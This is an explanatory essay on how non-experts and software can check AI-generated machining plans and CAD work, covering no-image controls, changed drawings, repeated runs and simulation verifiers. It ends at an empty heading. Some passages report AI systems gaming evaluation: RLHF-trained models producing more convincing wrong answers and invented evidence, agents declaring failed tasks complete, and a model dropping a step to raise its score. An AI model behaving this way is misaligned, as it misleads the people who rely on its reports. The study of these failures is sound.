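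Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this using two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote short programs. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more money for correct judgments.

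The training barely changed how often the models were right, but it made their wrong answers more convincing. On the reading questions, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Evaluators in an experiment have therefore reached the 70% false acceptance rate in the invented example, although they were working quickly on a different kind of task.

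In the programming experiment, evaluators typically tested a program on a couple of simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, some of its incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators thought of, while incorrect programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, and evaluators made more mistakes on them despite spending slightly longer. On the reading questions, the trained model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence.

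Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness, and those models' wrong answers misled people much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, caused the problem. The models were tiny by current standards, so the percentages aren't direct evidence about models of 2026. The later studies of people judging AI answers vary what the evaluator sees, so they don't settle whether the effect has grown or shrunk. The mechanism would apply to machining if the people who rated the plans weren't machinists. They might check that the speeds were reasonable and the steps complete, and a model could learn to satisfy them without learning where to put the clamp.

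### What OpenAI's demonstration showed

The commenter tried o3 because OpenAI's demonstration of it working with images had impressed them. OpenAI published "Thinking with images", a post with worked examples, on its own site on 16 April 2025. Two of the examples appear in the Chinese edition, *图像思考* (2025), with the questions in English.

In one example, the user uploads a photo of a notebook with upside-down writing and asks what it says. o3 rotates and crops the image and, after 20 seconds, reports a note about finishing a roadmap by 4 February. In the other example, the user asks for a red line through a maze, which takes o3 1 minute 44 seconds. Its program at first reads the whole picture as black, because the maze is drawn in black on a transparent background. o3 eventually finds the openings at the top and bottom, runs a standard search for a path between them and draws the result.

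Anyone can check both demonstrations, either by turning the photo round and reading the note or by following the red line with a finger and looking for places where it crosses a wall. Non-experts almost never accept a wrong answer on these tasks, so their approval is good evidence that an answer is correct.

Reading a notebook or solving a maze is strong evidence that a model can do those tasks, but Bayes' rule explains why it is weak evidence that the model can plan machining. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that a model can plan a routine part. If it can, it will read the notebook 99% of the time, and if it can't, it will still read the notebook 95% of the time. Seeing it succeed raises the 30% to only 31%. Seeing it fail would be more informative, lowering the figure to 8%, since a model that can't read a note probably can't read a drawing either.

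Non-experts may mistake fluent shop talk for shop skill because the two tend to go together in people. Someone who can talk about collets, thread reliefs and chatter has usually spent time in a workshop. A model can learn that vocabulary from text, so its fluency is much weaker evidence of shop skill.

OpenAI supported the examples with benchmark results. It reported 95.7% on V*, a test of finding things in images, and said that o3 and the smaller o4-mini had beaten all previous models on tests of chart reading, basic perception, and science and mathematics questions. This is better evidence than two chosen examples, because a benchmark has many questions and an answer key. But OpenAI ran all the models at high reasoning effort, which a casual user might not have been using. On the day of publication, it also revised o3's results on three benchmarks to reflect a change in the model's standing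 instructions, so the scores depended partly on the setup.

None of the benchmarks named in the post requires a machining plan, and the post doesn't claim that o3 can make one. Readers would have to infer from o3's ability to work with images that it can also tell them how to make a particular part.

### When a demonstration is good evidence

A demonstration can still prove that an AI model is able to do a task, which a hundred benchmark questions might not. For example, if someone competent has checked a model's plan for a lathe job and found it correct, the plan shows that a model can produce one from a drawing. This holds however many attempts it took and whether or not the person who posted the plan understood it. Andy's checks confirmed correct plans for a simple part, but no model produced a fully working plan for his harder one.

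Confirming that one answer is right doesn't show how often the model gets it right. A model that gets one plan in a hundred right has a 63% chance of producing at least one good plan in a hundred independent attempts. An expert could confirm that the plan is good, but the next person to ask for one would almost certainly get a bad one. A demonstration is much more informative if the person posting it says how many times they tried and includes the failures.

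The commenter's post did well by this standard because it linked to the whole answer, so a machinist could look for the step where the tool hits the clamp. A screenshot of the best paragraph, with a caption about the end of machining as a career, would have given a machinist much less to check.

Publishing a full answer lets experts check it, but they will only do so if they have the time and inclination. Approving a machining plan means going through every operation, which is a lot to ask of a stranger. If nobody objects to a posted plan, machinists may have found nothing wrong with it, or none of them may have read it, and a non-expert usually can't tell which.

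## What can a non-expert check alone?

Someone with a machining plan but no machinist to consult can still test the plan in several ways, the quickest of which takes about a minute. These tests can expose mistakes, but they cannot show that the plan will work in the shop.

### Asking again without the image

The no-image control tests whether the answer depends on the image. The person starts a new conversation and pastes in the question word for word, without the image and without mentioning that anything is missing.

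Suppose someone asks how to make the aluminium pin, and the model recommends a lathe, a collet, a few turning passes and a parting tool. If it recommends the same things without the drawing, the original answer isn't evidence that it read the drawing, because the words "aluminium pin" were enough to produce it. Karvonen's prompt included both a picture of the brass part and its dimensions in words, so a model could have worked out from the text alone that the part was slender. o3's warning about chatter may therefore not have depended on the picture.

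Asking the same question again without the image works best as a check when the answer appears only in the drawing, such as how far the hole is from the tip of the pin. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) interpret the results with a rule of thumb that a non-expert can also use. If the model gives the same answer in much the same words with and without the image, they treat the original answer as suspect. If the model says it can't answer without the image, they assume the original answer relied on it. If the model invents a different answer, they leave the case open, because the image may have informed the original answer or merely triggered another invention.

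### Descriptions of images that weren't there

Models often respond as if they can see an image when none is attached. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to models without any images. The set, Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including X-rays, circuit diagrams, floor plans and licence plates. GPT-5 then checked each response for any uncertainty or any mention that the image was missing.

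When the image was missing, models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered as if they could see it more than 60% of the time on average. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, described a circuit it had never received as an audio amplifier, and named the chip at its centre and the label on the volume control. The 60% figure may be slightly too high because GPT-5, which judged the answers, checked only whether they admitted the image was missing or expressed doubt, so a confident answer in general terms would also have counted.

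The request's wording made a large difference. When the researchers added a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models described absent images 90–100% of the time. Ordinary chat apps flagged the missing image more often than the programming interfaces used in the main test, but mentioning an attachment in the message removed most of this advantage. A non-expert who runs the control in an app may get a request for the drawing. This is the right response, but it doesn't show how much of the original plan the model could have written without the drawing.

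### What the mirage score measures

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six existing benchmarks, none of which consists of engineering drawings. They defined a mirage score for each model on each benchmark:

mirage score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%

Without the images, the four models tested kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%. On MMMU-Pro, which has 1,730 four-option questions on academic subjects, GPT-5.1 answered 829 (48%) correctly without the images, compared with 76% with them. Its mirage score, the share of its accuracy that it kept without the images, was therefore about 63%, even though MMMU-Pro's developers had already tried to remove questions that a text-only model could answer.

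Part of any mirage score comes from luck. Random guesses among four options would be right 25% of the time, which would give GPT-5.1 a score of 33%. In the same study, researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading image-reading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Luck can't explain that result, so the questions themselves must have contained clues to the answers.

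Models may not use all these clues when they know they are guessing. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 categories and better in five. The researchers suspect that a model acting as if it has an image uses hidden patterns that it doesn't use when guessing openly. The guessing prompt also asked for a reason, so the two conditions differed in more than one way. Still, the result is a good reason not to mention the missing drawing in a no-image control, since that could make the model look more dependent on the drawing than it is.

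A model with a high mirage score can guess its way through much of a benchmark without the images, but it may still use them when it has them. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, 60 of which can be answered from the text alone. One model inspects every image and gets 80 questions right. Another looks only when the text isn't enough, and also gets 80 right: those 60 plus 20 of the others. Without images, both get 60 right, so both have a mirage score of 75%. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images. Ben-Levi and colleagues point out that a response alone can't show whether the model relied on its image. They instead looked for signs inside two openly available models, which a non-expert can't do with a chat app.

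To compare how well models use images, Asadi and colleagues discarded every question that any of the models had answered correctly without the image. This removed about three-quarters of the questions in three benchmarks. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. The filter partly explains the drop, because it also removes questions answered correctly by luck, leaving only those that every model got wrong without the image. The researchers use the filtered scores to rank the models and warn against treating the scores as absolute measures.

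### Why it happens, and whether newer models do it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to training. A model learns from images paired with questions and answers, and training adjusts it to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The best possible model that ignores the images has a higher loss than the best one that uses them, but only by this amount:

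H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H is the average uncertainty about the answer, A. The first term is the uncertainty that remains once the question, Q, is known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the image, V, is also known. If the answers are mostly predictable from the questions, the difference is close to zero, and training does little to favour a model that uses the image. Ordinary training data also contain no examples of a missing or wrong image, so the model never learns to decline to answer in those cases.

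The formula can help in choosing a question for the control. A drawing can remove little uncertainty about "How would a shop make a pin like this?" but a lot about "How far is the hole from the tip?" Ahmed and colleagues found such differences across ten subject areas, with the image raising accuracy by only 1 percentage point in one area and by 77 in another.

Newer models still have the problem. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, with suitable, blank and unrelated images. The models answered when they should have declined in 57.3–75.0% of all cases. Only three-quarters of the images were unsuitable, so the maximum was 75%, and even the best model answered about 76% of the questions it should have declined. These figures aren't comparable with the 60% from Phantom-0, which used no images.

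Individual models can differ much more. In *Learning to Look*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an image contained a particular object without giving them any visual information. Gemma-4-12B said yes 42.9% of the time and Qwen3-VL-8B 2.5%. After further training on ordinary image questions, Qwen3-VL-8B's rate rose to 31.2%, which fits Ahmed and colleagues' explanation. A non-expert should therefore run the control on the model they are using.

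### Changing one detail of the drawing

A non-expert can do the changed-image test in a few minutes with an image editor. They change one detail of the drawing, write down how the answer should change, and ask the question again in a new conversation.

A non-expert could change the diameter of the pin's shank from 0.250 to 0.375 inch. At the same cutting speed of 200 feet per minute, the rotation speed should fall from 3,200 to about 2,130 revolutions per minute, and the shank's length would fall from ten times its diameter to less than seven. The position of the hole and the size of the head should stay the same. They could also move the hole from 0.25 to 1.25 inches from the tip, changing both the drawn hole and the figure beside it so that they agree.

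If the model still puts the hole a quarter of an inch from the tip, its answer is wrong for the new drawing, and it may not have read the position in the old one either. If the answer changes as predicted, the model probably read that detail. A non-expert should also submit the original drawing twice, because answers to the same drawing vary from run to run. The test can't show that the model read the other details or can use them correctly.

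Making a small change to an image tests a model harder than replacing the whole image. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline to answer when the image was blank or didn't match the question, which reduced unsupported answers from 45–88% of such cases to 3–18%. Most of the remaining errors involved a wrong image of the same kind as the right one, so a model might reject a photo of a cat but still answer from a drawing of a different pin.

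### Matching a drawing to a part

Changing a number on a drawing tests whether the model reads the writing, but not whether it can work out the shape. In *Blueprint2CAD*, Valverde, Xie-Li and colleagues (2026) gave six models a line drawing and a shaded computer image, usually from a different angle, and asked whether both showed the same part. Half the pairs matched, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and the models were right 52–67% of the time. In a second task, the models had to choose the matching image from four, all seen from the same side as the drawing. They scored between 27% and 69%, and guessing would have scored 25%.

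Most of the models were heavily biased towards one answer. When the drawings had dimensions, Claude Sonnet 5 answered yes for 84.8% of the matching pairs but also for 66.9% of the non-matching pairs. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered yes for only 41.2% of the matching pairs and 7.2% of the non-matching pairs. A user should therefore give more weight to a yes from Gemini than to one from Claude. By Bayes' rule, if there is a 50% chance that a drawing and an image match, a yes from Claude raises it to 56%, and a yes from Gemini raises it to 85%.

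Adding dimensions to the drawings didn't significantly improve any model's accuracy, and it made Claude's worse. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't significantly help either, though it changed the direction of some models' bias. With undimensioned drawings, Claude recognised 98% of matching pairs when the image showed the part's right side but only 46% when it showed the top.

Valverde and colleagues used clean, computer-generated drawings without title blocks or cutaway views. Half the parts had complicated curved surfaces, so the results may not apply to a simple pin. But they are a reason for the changed-image test to include moving a feature as well as changing a number. They also suggest that a user shouldn't settle a doubt by asking the model whether a drawing and a photograph show the same part.

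### Running the question several times

A person can also ask the same question in several new conversations and list the facts in each answer side by side. If ten answers split six to four over whether the hole crosses the shank or runs down its length, at least four are wrong. In general, if the largest group that agrees on a point contains m of the n answers, at least n − m are wrong about it.

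When all ten runs agree, the minimum number of wrong runs is zero, but all ten could still be wrong. How strongly their agreement supports the answer depends on why the model makes mistakes. Suppose it has a 20% chance of misreading a detail that has only two possible readings. If the runs make mistakes independently, the chance that the shared reading is wrong falls to about 0.1% after five runs agree. But if there is a 20% chance that something in the drawing misleads the model every time, that chance is still 20% after five runs agree. A non-expert can't usually tell which situation they are in.

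A model can give the same answer repeatedly even without an image. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images without supplying them, 200 times for each of five kinds of image. Its answers leaned towards disease, with heart attacks and melanoma among the most common. Repeating the no-image control can show whether a model also tends to give the same answer about pins when it has no image.

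Comparing answers from different models can expose made-up details that a single model would repeat if asked again. When Asadi and colleagues asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, without providing the slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both in textbook detail. But different models may make the same mistake if a feature is hard to see or if they learned from similar text.

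Many differences between machining plans are choices that the machinist can make, so they aren't contradictions. But if two statements disagree about what the drawing shows, at least one is wrong, because the drawing has only one right reading.

| One run | Another run | Can both be right? |
|---|---|---|
| The shank is 0.250 inch across | The shank is 0.500 inch across | No |
| The hole crosses the shank | The hole runs down its length | No |
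| Start with a 5/8-inch bar | Start with a 3/4-inch bar | Yes |
| Support the tip with the tailstock | Cut to size in one deep pass without a tailstock | Possibly |
| The job is impossible without a tailstock | Here is a plan without a tailstock | No, but both models' plans might work |

In the last row, a non-expert can tell that the word "impossible" conflicts with the other plan. They would still need a machinist to find out whether that plan works.

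### Adding up, looking up and narrowing the question

The next checks take longer because the reader has to go through the answer claim by claim. To check the lengths, the reader can sketch the part and write every number from the answer on the sketch. The lengths along the pin should add up to the total, and the bar should be long enough for the part, the grip and the width of the parting tool.

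Permitted deviations add up too. The pin's drawing gives 3.00 inches for the whole length and 0.50 for the head. Under the U.S. Army's convention, each may vary by 0.010 either way, so the pin can be 2.99 to 3.01 inches long and the head 0.49 to 0.51. The shank, which is the rest of the pin, can therefore be 2.48 to 2.52 inches long. An answer that rejects a pin for having a 2.485-inch shank is wrong, because it applies the 0.010 limit to a shank length of 2.50, which the drawing doesn't specify. Arithmetic like this can refute a claim, but figures that agree don't prove one, since they may all come from the same misread dimension.

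When an answer cites a standard, a non-expert can look up the clause, although this can be slow and publishers charge for many standards. Looking it up can reveal an invented clause or a misquoted number, but not whether the drawing overrides the rule or whether the answer left out another rule that applies.

Asking about one feature at a time gives shorter answers that are easier to compare with the drawing. Open questions are safer than yes/no questions because some models readily say yes. "What crosses the shank, and where?" requires the model to find the hole, which "Is there a hole near the tip?" already mentions. The person can also ask about a feature the pin doesn't have, such as the size of the thread on its tip. A model that gives a size has made it up.

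Narrow questions can also reveal mistakes that are hard to see in a vague plan. If the AI says only to hold the shank in a collet block while drilling, the person can ask how far from the tip the block extends to find out whether it covers the hole. But a plan can be wrong even when each answer is right, because the steps also have to work together.

### Trying a part that someone has already made

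A check that takes more effort is to try the model on a similar drawing whose finished part and machining plan already exist. A workshop might lend both from an old job. A non-expert can then check the model's reading of the drawing against the part without understanding the drawing conventions, for example by measuring the shank with a calliper or holding the part up to the light to see whether a hole goes right through.

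The plan is less helpful because the model may suggest a different method that also works. Another slender part with a crosswise hole would be a better guide for someone who wants to make the pin than a short, thick one.

One success is weak evidence that a model reads similar drawings reliably. A model that misread 45% of them would still have about a 5% chance of reading five in a row correctly, so five successes can't rule out a failure rate that high with the usual 95% confidence. Thirty successes in a row would rule out failure rates above about 10% at the same confidence level. Few non-experts will have 30 suitable parts, but one failure on a part that resembles theirs is enough reason to distrust the model's reading of a new drawing.

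Published exercises, such as the University of Florida's lathe part, are easier to find, but they may have been in a model's training data. Asadi and colleagues found that just naming a benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on it when the model was given no images. An unpublished job avoids this problem. Changing a few dimensions of a published exercise reduces it, though the plan may then need changes that only a machinist could work out.

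### Asking the model to check itself

Asking the model to review its own answer takes only one more message, but there is little evidence on whether it helps, and most of that is discouraging. In Andy's lathe-planning test, models didn't score higher after reviewing their own plans. Miah and colleagues tested a narrower self-check, in which models stated whether the image suited the question while answering it. The more capable models corrected some of their mistakes, but the weaker ones called most images suitable. The researchers concluded that the method was unreliable on its own and combined it with four other signals.

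A review can still be useful. If the model's review now includes a warning that the drill will hit the clamp, the person can check this with a sketch. If it retracts a claim about the drawing, either the original answer or the review is wrong, and the person can go back to the drawing. If it only states that the plan is sound, the person has learned very little.

### One answer about the pin

Suppose a model's plan for the pin is to grip a 5/8-inch aluminium bar in a collet with 3.00 inches sticking out, and drill a small hole in the end for the tailstock's centre. The next step is to turn the shank to 0.250 inch in three passes, each 0.050 inch deep. The last steps are to turn the head to 0.50 inch, part off the pin, and use a mill to drill the crosswise hole a quarter of an inch from the tip.

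When the non-expert leaves out the drawing, the model's reply is a request for it. When they move the hole to 1.25 inches from the tip, the answer changes to match. Three more runs with the original drawing give the same dimensions, although one starts with a thicker bar, which is a legitimate choice. The answer seems to be based on the drawing.

The non-expert can then find two mistakes with arithmetic. Turning a 0.625-inch bar down to 0.250 means removing 0.1875 inch all round, but three passes of 0.050 remove only 0.150, which would leave the shank 0.325 inch thick. The pin also takes up all 3.00 inches of bar outside the collet, leaving no room for the parting tool. When the non-expert points this out, the model adds a fourth pass of 0.0375 inch and lets 3.25 inches stick out, which makes the arithmetic correct.

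Next, the non-expert compares every cut in the plan with the drawing. The plan puts a small hole in the end of the shank for the tailstock, but the drawing doesn't show one. The customer decides whether the hole can stay, and the non-expert can ask without any machining knowledge.

The non-expert still doesn't know whether the tailstock will bow the shank, whether the passes will cause chatter as the shank gets thinner, or how to hold the finished pin on the mill. They would have to ask a machinist, and a stranger is more likely to answer three specific questions than to review the whole plan.

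## What can geometry and simulation software check?

Software can take over much of the measuring and arithmetic, but only if the answer is a file that a program can open. A verifier is a program that tests such a file against stated requirements. If an AI produces a 3D model of the aluminium pin, a verifier can measure the pin and compare each measurement with the drawing.

A CAD (computer-aided design) file describes the shape of the finished part, which a verifier can measure directly. G-code lists the movements a computer-controlled machine follows to cut the part. To check it, a program first has to simulate the cutting and work out what shape would be left.

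### Measuring the pin

Someone has to write the requirements before the verifier can run. For the pin, they might require a single solid 3.00 inches long, with a shank 0.250 ± 0.002 inch across and a hole crossing the shank a quarter inch from the tip. If the model runs the hole along the pin's length instead, the verifier detects metal where the crosswise hole should be and rejects the file. But a pin with no hole would pass if the person forgot to list the hole as a requirement.

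In *EngiWorld*, Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026) built verifiers for 1,301 engineering tasks. The verifiers reopen each submitted file and extract what the task calls for, such as a part's profile at a given cross-section or the volume of stray metal left in a hole. Measurements must be within a set tolerance of the requirement, as tight as 0.005 mm for some profiles. Circuit connections must match exactly, and a missing or unreadable file fails.

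Software also commonly checks whether the shape is a valid solid. Its surface must close completely and must not pass through itself, so that every point is clearly inside or outside the part. A program can check this without knowing what the part is for, so a pin with its hole in the wrong place can still pass.

### How MillBill simulates a cut

*MillBill* (2026), by researchers at Lomonosov Moscow State University, Innopolis University and elsewhere, describes a system of the same name that turns a CAD file into a milling program. The system starts with the part's exact shape, the shape of the stock and the material. Software finds the holes, pockets and slots, chooses which sides to cut from, and prepares a standard plan. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, can then change the operations, tools and cutting speeds, but it never writes coordinates. Ordinary geometry software calculates the cutter's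 path, writes the G-code and simulates the result.

The simulator keeps a list of every move the cutter makes. To find out whether a point in the stock would survive, it looks for a move that takes the cutter through that point. A flat-ended cutter of radius R removes a point if, at some moment during a move, both of these hold:

horizontal distance from the point to the cutter's axis ≤ R

height of the point ≥ height of the cutter's tip

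The simulation also treats quick repositioning moves as cuts, so if the program drives the cutter through the finished part on its way to the next hole, the simulated part is missing metal there.

The simulator then compares what is left with what the customer wanted. It spreads 600,000 points over the surface that the finished part should have. At each point it looks 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1 mm outside the surface, and the same distances inside. If it finds metal at all four outside positions, the part has excess material there. If metal is missing at all four inside positions, the cutter has gouged the part. The score is the share of the surface with neither fault:

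score = (area with no excess and no gouge / total area) × 100%

Software corrects some of the faults and reports the rest to the language model, which can propose changes. MillBill builds the program at most three times for each side it cuts from and keeps the best version.

### What a score of 97.4% means

The developers tried MillBill on 100 parts from GrabCAD, a public library of CAD models. They compared it with AI agents, models that can run programs and work through a task in many steps. Each agent received the same CAD files but had to write its own geometry code and G-code.

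| System | Average share of surface within 0.1 mm |
|---|---|
| MillBill | 97.4% |
| MillBill's standard plan, without a language model | 97.0% |
| Agent on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% |
| Agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.0% |
| Agent on Qwen3.8-27B | 7.9% |

The Astra average covers 99 parts and the Qwen agent's covers 82, because the remaining parts produced no score. On those 82 parts, the Qwen agent averaged less than the 10.6% it would have scored by leaving the stock uncut.

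The comparison favours MillBill somewhat. It could revise its programs using the same simulator that calculated the final score, while the Astra and Opus agents had a budget of $2 per part and no feedback on their programs. With only one build, MillBill scored 95.6%, about a point ahead of Astra.

These percentages are shares of surface area, so they don't show how many parts a customer could use. Suppose the pin's crosswise hole is a sixteenth of an inch across. The wall of the hole makes up about 1.5% of the pin's surface, so a program that never drilled it would score about 98.5%, which is higher than MillBill's average. A program that drilled it in the wrong place would score about 98.3%. A machinist could still drill the missing hole, but the misplaced one ruins the pin. *MillBill* therefore reports gouges separately. They covered 0.54% of the surface for MillBill, 1.50% for the Astra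 agent and 4.76% for the Opus agent.

The results for individual parts look different from the averages. The Astra agent's score rounds to 100.0% on 29 parts, and MillBill's does on only one. But the agent scored below 80% on seven parts, including 1.1% on one, while MillBill did so on three. A shop that could simulate each program and throw away the failures might prefer the agent.

The 0.1 mm limit is also looser than the tolerances on many drawings. If the pin's shank were 0.007 inch too thick, its surface would be off by only 0.0035 inch (0.09 mm), so the simulator would accept it, although the drawing allows only 0.002 inch. When the developers rescored the same programs with a limit of 0.05 mm, the Astra agent narrowly overtook MillBill, 90.2% to 89.3%.

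Most of MillBill's score comes from its geometry software. Adding the language model raised the scores of 43 parts and lowered those of 23, for an average gain of less than half a percentage point. Choosing which sides to cut from mattered far more. Cutting every part from the top alone lowered the average to 66.4%. The claim that a small open model beat Astra at machining could easily mislead people, since the same model scored 7.9% when it had to do the geometry itself.

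All these systems started from exact CAD files, so they never had to read a drawing or a photograph. Most of the models in Karvonen's 2025 test failed at that stage.

### What the simulation leaves out

MillBill's simulator treats machining as pure geometry. It leaves out workholding, vibration, tool wear and tool deflection (the cutter bending under load). It doesn't check whether the cutter or its holder hits a clamp, and it doesn't simulate thread-cutting tools. MillBill estimates cutting forces to keep each cut within the machine's power, but it doesn't predict how far anything bends.

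The simulator doesn't check that the part fits in the machine either. Six of the 100 parts are too long for a typical three-axis mill, the longest at 1.84 metres, yet MillBill scored 98.8% on those six.

The simulator would miss many of the errors that Karvonen found in 2025. It has no collet block, so a drill could pass straight through where the block should be and leave a perfect hole. For the same reason, it would accept a plan that faces the part inside the collet or clamps it by fragile threads. It also doesn't model chatter or the bending of slender parts. It would catch some of the other errors he found, though. A missing flat would leave excess metal, and an invented hole would count as a gouge, as would the damage from a spot drill too wide to fit beside the shoulder.

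A simulator could include the clamp if someone described its shape and position. Bending and chatter are harder to add because they also depend on the cutting forces and how rigidly the machine holds the part.

A program can also score well without doing everything in its plan. On one part, MillBill's first program gouged 7.5% of the surface. The language model took out the deburring step, which removes sharp edges, and the score rose from 92.5% to 99.9%. Simulated cutting leaves no burrs, so skipping the step didn't lower the score, but a workshop might still have to deburr the part by hand. The software had also skipped the plan's step for milling the rounded corners because it had no way to carry it out, and the part still scored 99.9%.

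### Passing every requirement

Gao and colleagues use a stricter rule for most of their tasks. A task with K requirements gets the score

S = φ₁ × φ₂ × … × φ_K

where each φ is 1 if the file meets that requirement and 0 if it doesn't. One zero makes the whole product zero. The pin without its hole, which would score 98.5% in MillBill's simulation, gets nothing under this rule. The rule is also hard on work that is nearly right. If a model has a 95% chance of meeting each of 20 independent requirements, it passes the task only 36% of the time.

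The tasks range from mechanical parts to circuit boards and buildings, and use 26 professional software packages. Gao and colleagues tested seven models on 306 of them. Claude Opus 5 did best with 44.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 38.6, and there were 129 tasks on which every model scored zero. The overall score is close to a pass rate, but 33 tasks asked for an improved design and gave partial credit to any design that met all the constraints. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 weren't among the seven models.

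In 36 of the tasks, the agent had to build a model from drawings. Opus 5 passed 66.7% of these, Qwen3.8 Max 52.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 50.0%, while the other four models passed between 19.4% and 30.6%. Opus 5 did better on these tasks than it did overall because they happened to use software that the models handle well. Compared with written tasks in the same software, having to read a drawing lowered the agents' scores by about a third.

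Machining was the weakest area. On the 16 tasks that involved preparing a machining program, no model scored above 12.5. These scores aren't directly comparable with the Astra agent's much higher 94.3% in MillBill's test, because the models and tasks were different and MillBill gives credit for a part that is mostly right.

The all-criteria rule can also fail a good design. Gao and colleagues tested four design problems in two versions. The long version prescribed four software packages in a fixed order and required 18 files, and all 28 runs failed. The short version required only the finished assembly, and 13 of 28 runs passed. On one of these problems, Gemini 3.7 Flash failed the long version because its log file was 478 bytes, below the 500-byte minimum. It passed the short version, where the verifier checked only the geometry.

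Gao and colleagues give less evidence on false acceptance, the error that matters most to someone relying on a pass. They required each verifier to reject deliberately flawed work, but the 42 flawed submissions in their published summary were either empty or contained a report of results with no design. A program that only checked for a design file would have rejected all 42. The summary therefore doesn't show how often the verifiers would accept a part with one hole slightly out of place.

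### Work that the agent declared complete

Gao and colleagues analysed 1,506 failed runs and found that in 712 of them, nearly half, the agent had declared the task complete. Weaker models often ran out of steps, while stronger ones usually declared the task complete even though they had failed. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 87% of its failed runs and Opus 5 in 74%.

A model's declaration that a run is complete deserves only limited trust. Opus 5 declared 124 of its failed runs complete, and at most 139 of its runs earned any credit. Even if it declared all 139 complete, only about 53% of its declarations were for runs that earned credit.

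In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol declared a camera mount complete although one hole still contained 3.7 cubic millimetres of material, above the limit of 0.1. A picture of the finished 3D model doesn't reliably reveal such faults. When Gao and colleagues let agents view images of their own work on tasks without a drawing, one of three AI models improved and two got worse. A picture can show that a hole exists, but to check the hole's depth and angle, the agent has to measure them in the file.

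### Valid parts with the wrong shape

In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026) at Zhejiang University tested GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting. They inspected the results separately, looking more closely at parts that had passed automatic checks.

Astra built CAD models from engineering drawings in eight cases, and in six of them every part was a valid solid. Most of those six still had errors that mattered. Astra left two small holes out of a simple bracket. In an engine block, some holes that should have gone through stopped partway. The parts of a vice were all valid, but some overlapped when the researchers put them together. Only one of the three models with several parts could be assembled properly.

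All three of Astra's brackets were valid solids, so the validity check didn't separate the two good ones from the one with missing holes. Astra included those holes in a run without most of the dimensions and in another without web search. The check can also reject a part that is nearly right, as it did with a model whose only reported fault was the bevel at the mouth of a threaded hole.

On another drawing, Astra read an upside-down 6 as a 9 and made a hexagonal head 9 mm thick instead of 6 mm. Geometry software would accept either thickness as a valid solid, so only a comparison with the drawing would reveal the mistake.

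### Requirements that nobody listed

In another test, Astra designed parts and machines from written descriptions. The researchers checked each design against a list of requirements, and all 12 designs met every item. Eleven also passed the validity check.

One of the 12 was a robotic gripper with a motor that turns a small gear to move two fingers. The design met all 12 of its listed requirements, and all 47 parts were valid. But Zou and colleagues found a 0.1 mm gap all around between the motor shaft and the gear, with nothing to fasten them together, so the motor could spin without moving the fingers. In another design, an impeller, Astra left a gap between the upper part of the main blades and the hub.

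The gripper's list covered its dimensions and the positions of its gears and fingers because the description had specified its shape. When a description specified what a machine had to do, the researchers' criteria also covered the connections that transmit motion. Astra's design for a small helicopter left the rotor's control links disconnected and met only nine of its 12 requirements. A list can therefore be used to find a missing connection, but only if its writer thinks to include that connection as a requirement.

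Some requirements also passed based on a calculation. According to the design calculations, Astra's bench vice would clamp with a force of about 1,150 newtons when someone applied 100 newtons by hand. Zou and colleagues point out that results like this depend on assumptions about loads and materials. A verifier can confirm that the number exceeds the minimum even if those assumptions are wrong.

### Changing a dimension and revising the work

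A CAD model can have the right shape and still go wrong when an engineer changes it. Suppose someone lengthens the pin's shank by half an inch. The hole should move with the tip and stay a quarter of an inch from it. If the file instead fixes the hole's distance from the head, the hole ends up three-quarters of an inch from the tip.

Zou and colleagues tested this by giving Astra 11 finished shapes to rebuild as editable models. Only six of the rebuilt models were valid solids, and the researchers made ten separate edits to each of those. Of the 60 edits, 52 worked. In one failure, making a housing deeper added material that closed its holes. Four of the 11 models passed the validity check and all ten edits. It would be accurate to report either that 87% of edits succeeded or that 36% of models were fit to edit, but the second figure is more useful to an engineer who needs a working model.

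Astra could inspect and revise its own work in all these tests, sometimes for hours. Its revisions added missing features and improved some designs, but Zou and colleagues found that errors often rose and fell from one version to the next, and fixing one fault could introduce another.

MillBill's revisions helped more consistently, raising its average from 95.6% after one build to 97.2% after two and 97.4% after three. One reason is that it keeps the version that has measured best so far, so a bad revision does no harm. But measurement alone isn't enough, since the Qwen agent that scored 7.9% had also received two rounds of simulator feedback.

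### What a pass means

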